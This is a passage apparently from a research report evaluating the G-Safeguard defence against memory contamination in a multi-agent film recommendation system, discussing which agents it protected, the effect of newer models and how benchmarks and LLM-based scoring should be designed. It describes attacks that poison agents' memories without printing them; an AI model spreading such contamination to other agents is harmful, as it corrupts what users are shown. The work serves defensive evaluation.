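G-Safeguard protected the user agents well in all three settings. It didn't protect the film agents when each user considered one film at a time, but it reduced their contamination by a third when each user considered three. A benchmark that only had users consider one film at a time, or scored only the user agents, would misrepresent how well the defence works.

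The language model matters too, because systems built on newer models were harder to attack. A benchmark would have to record the exact model, and organisers might be unable to repeat an old result if the provider had withdrawn that model. In this study, the team used a second language model to identify contaminated memories. They spot-checked the results with automatic text matching but haven't fully compared them with human judgements, so the scoring method still needs testing.
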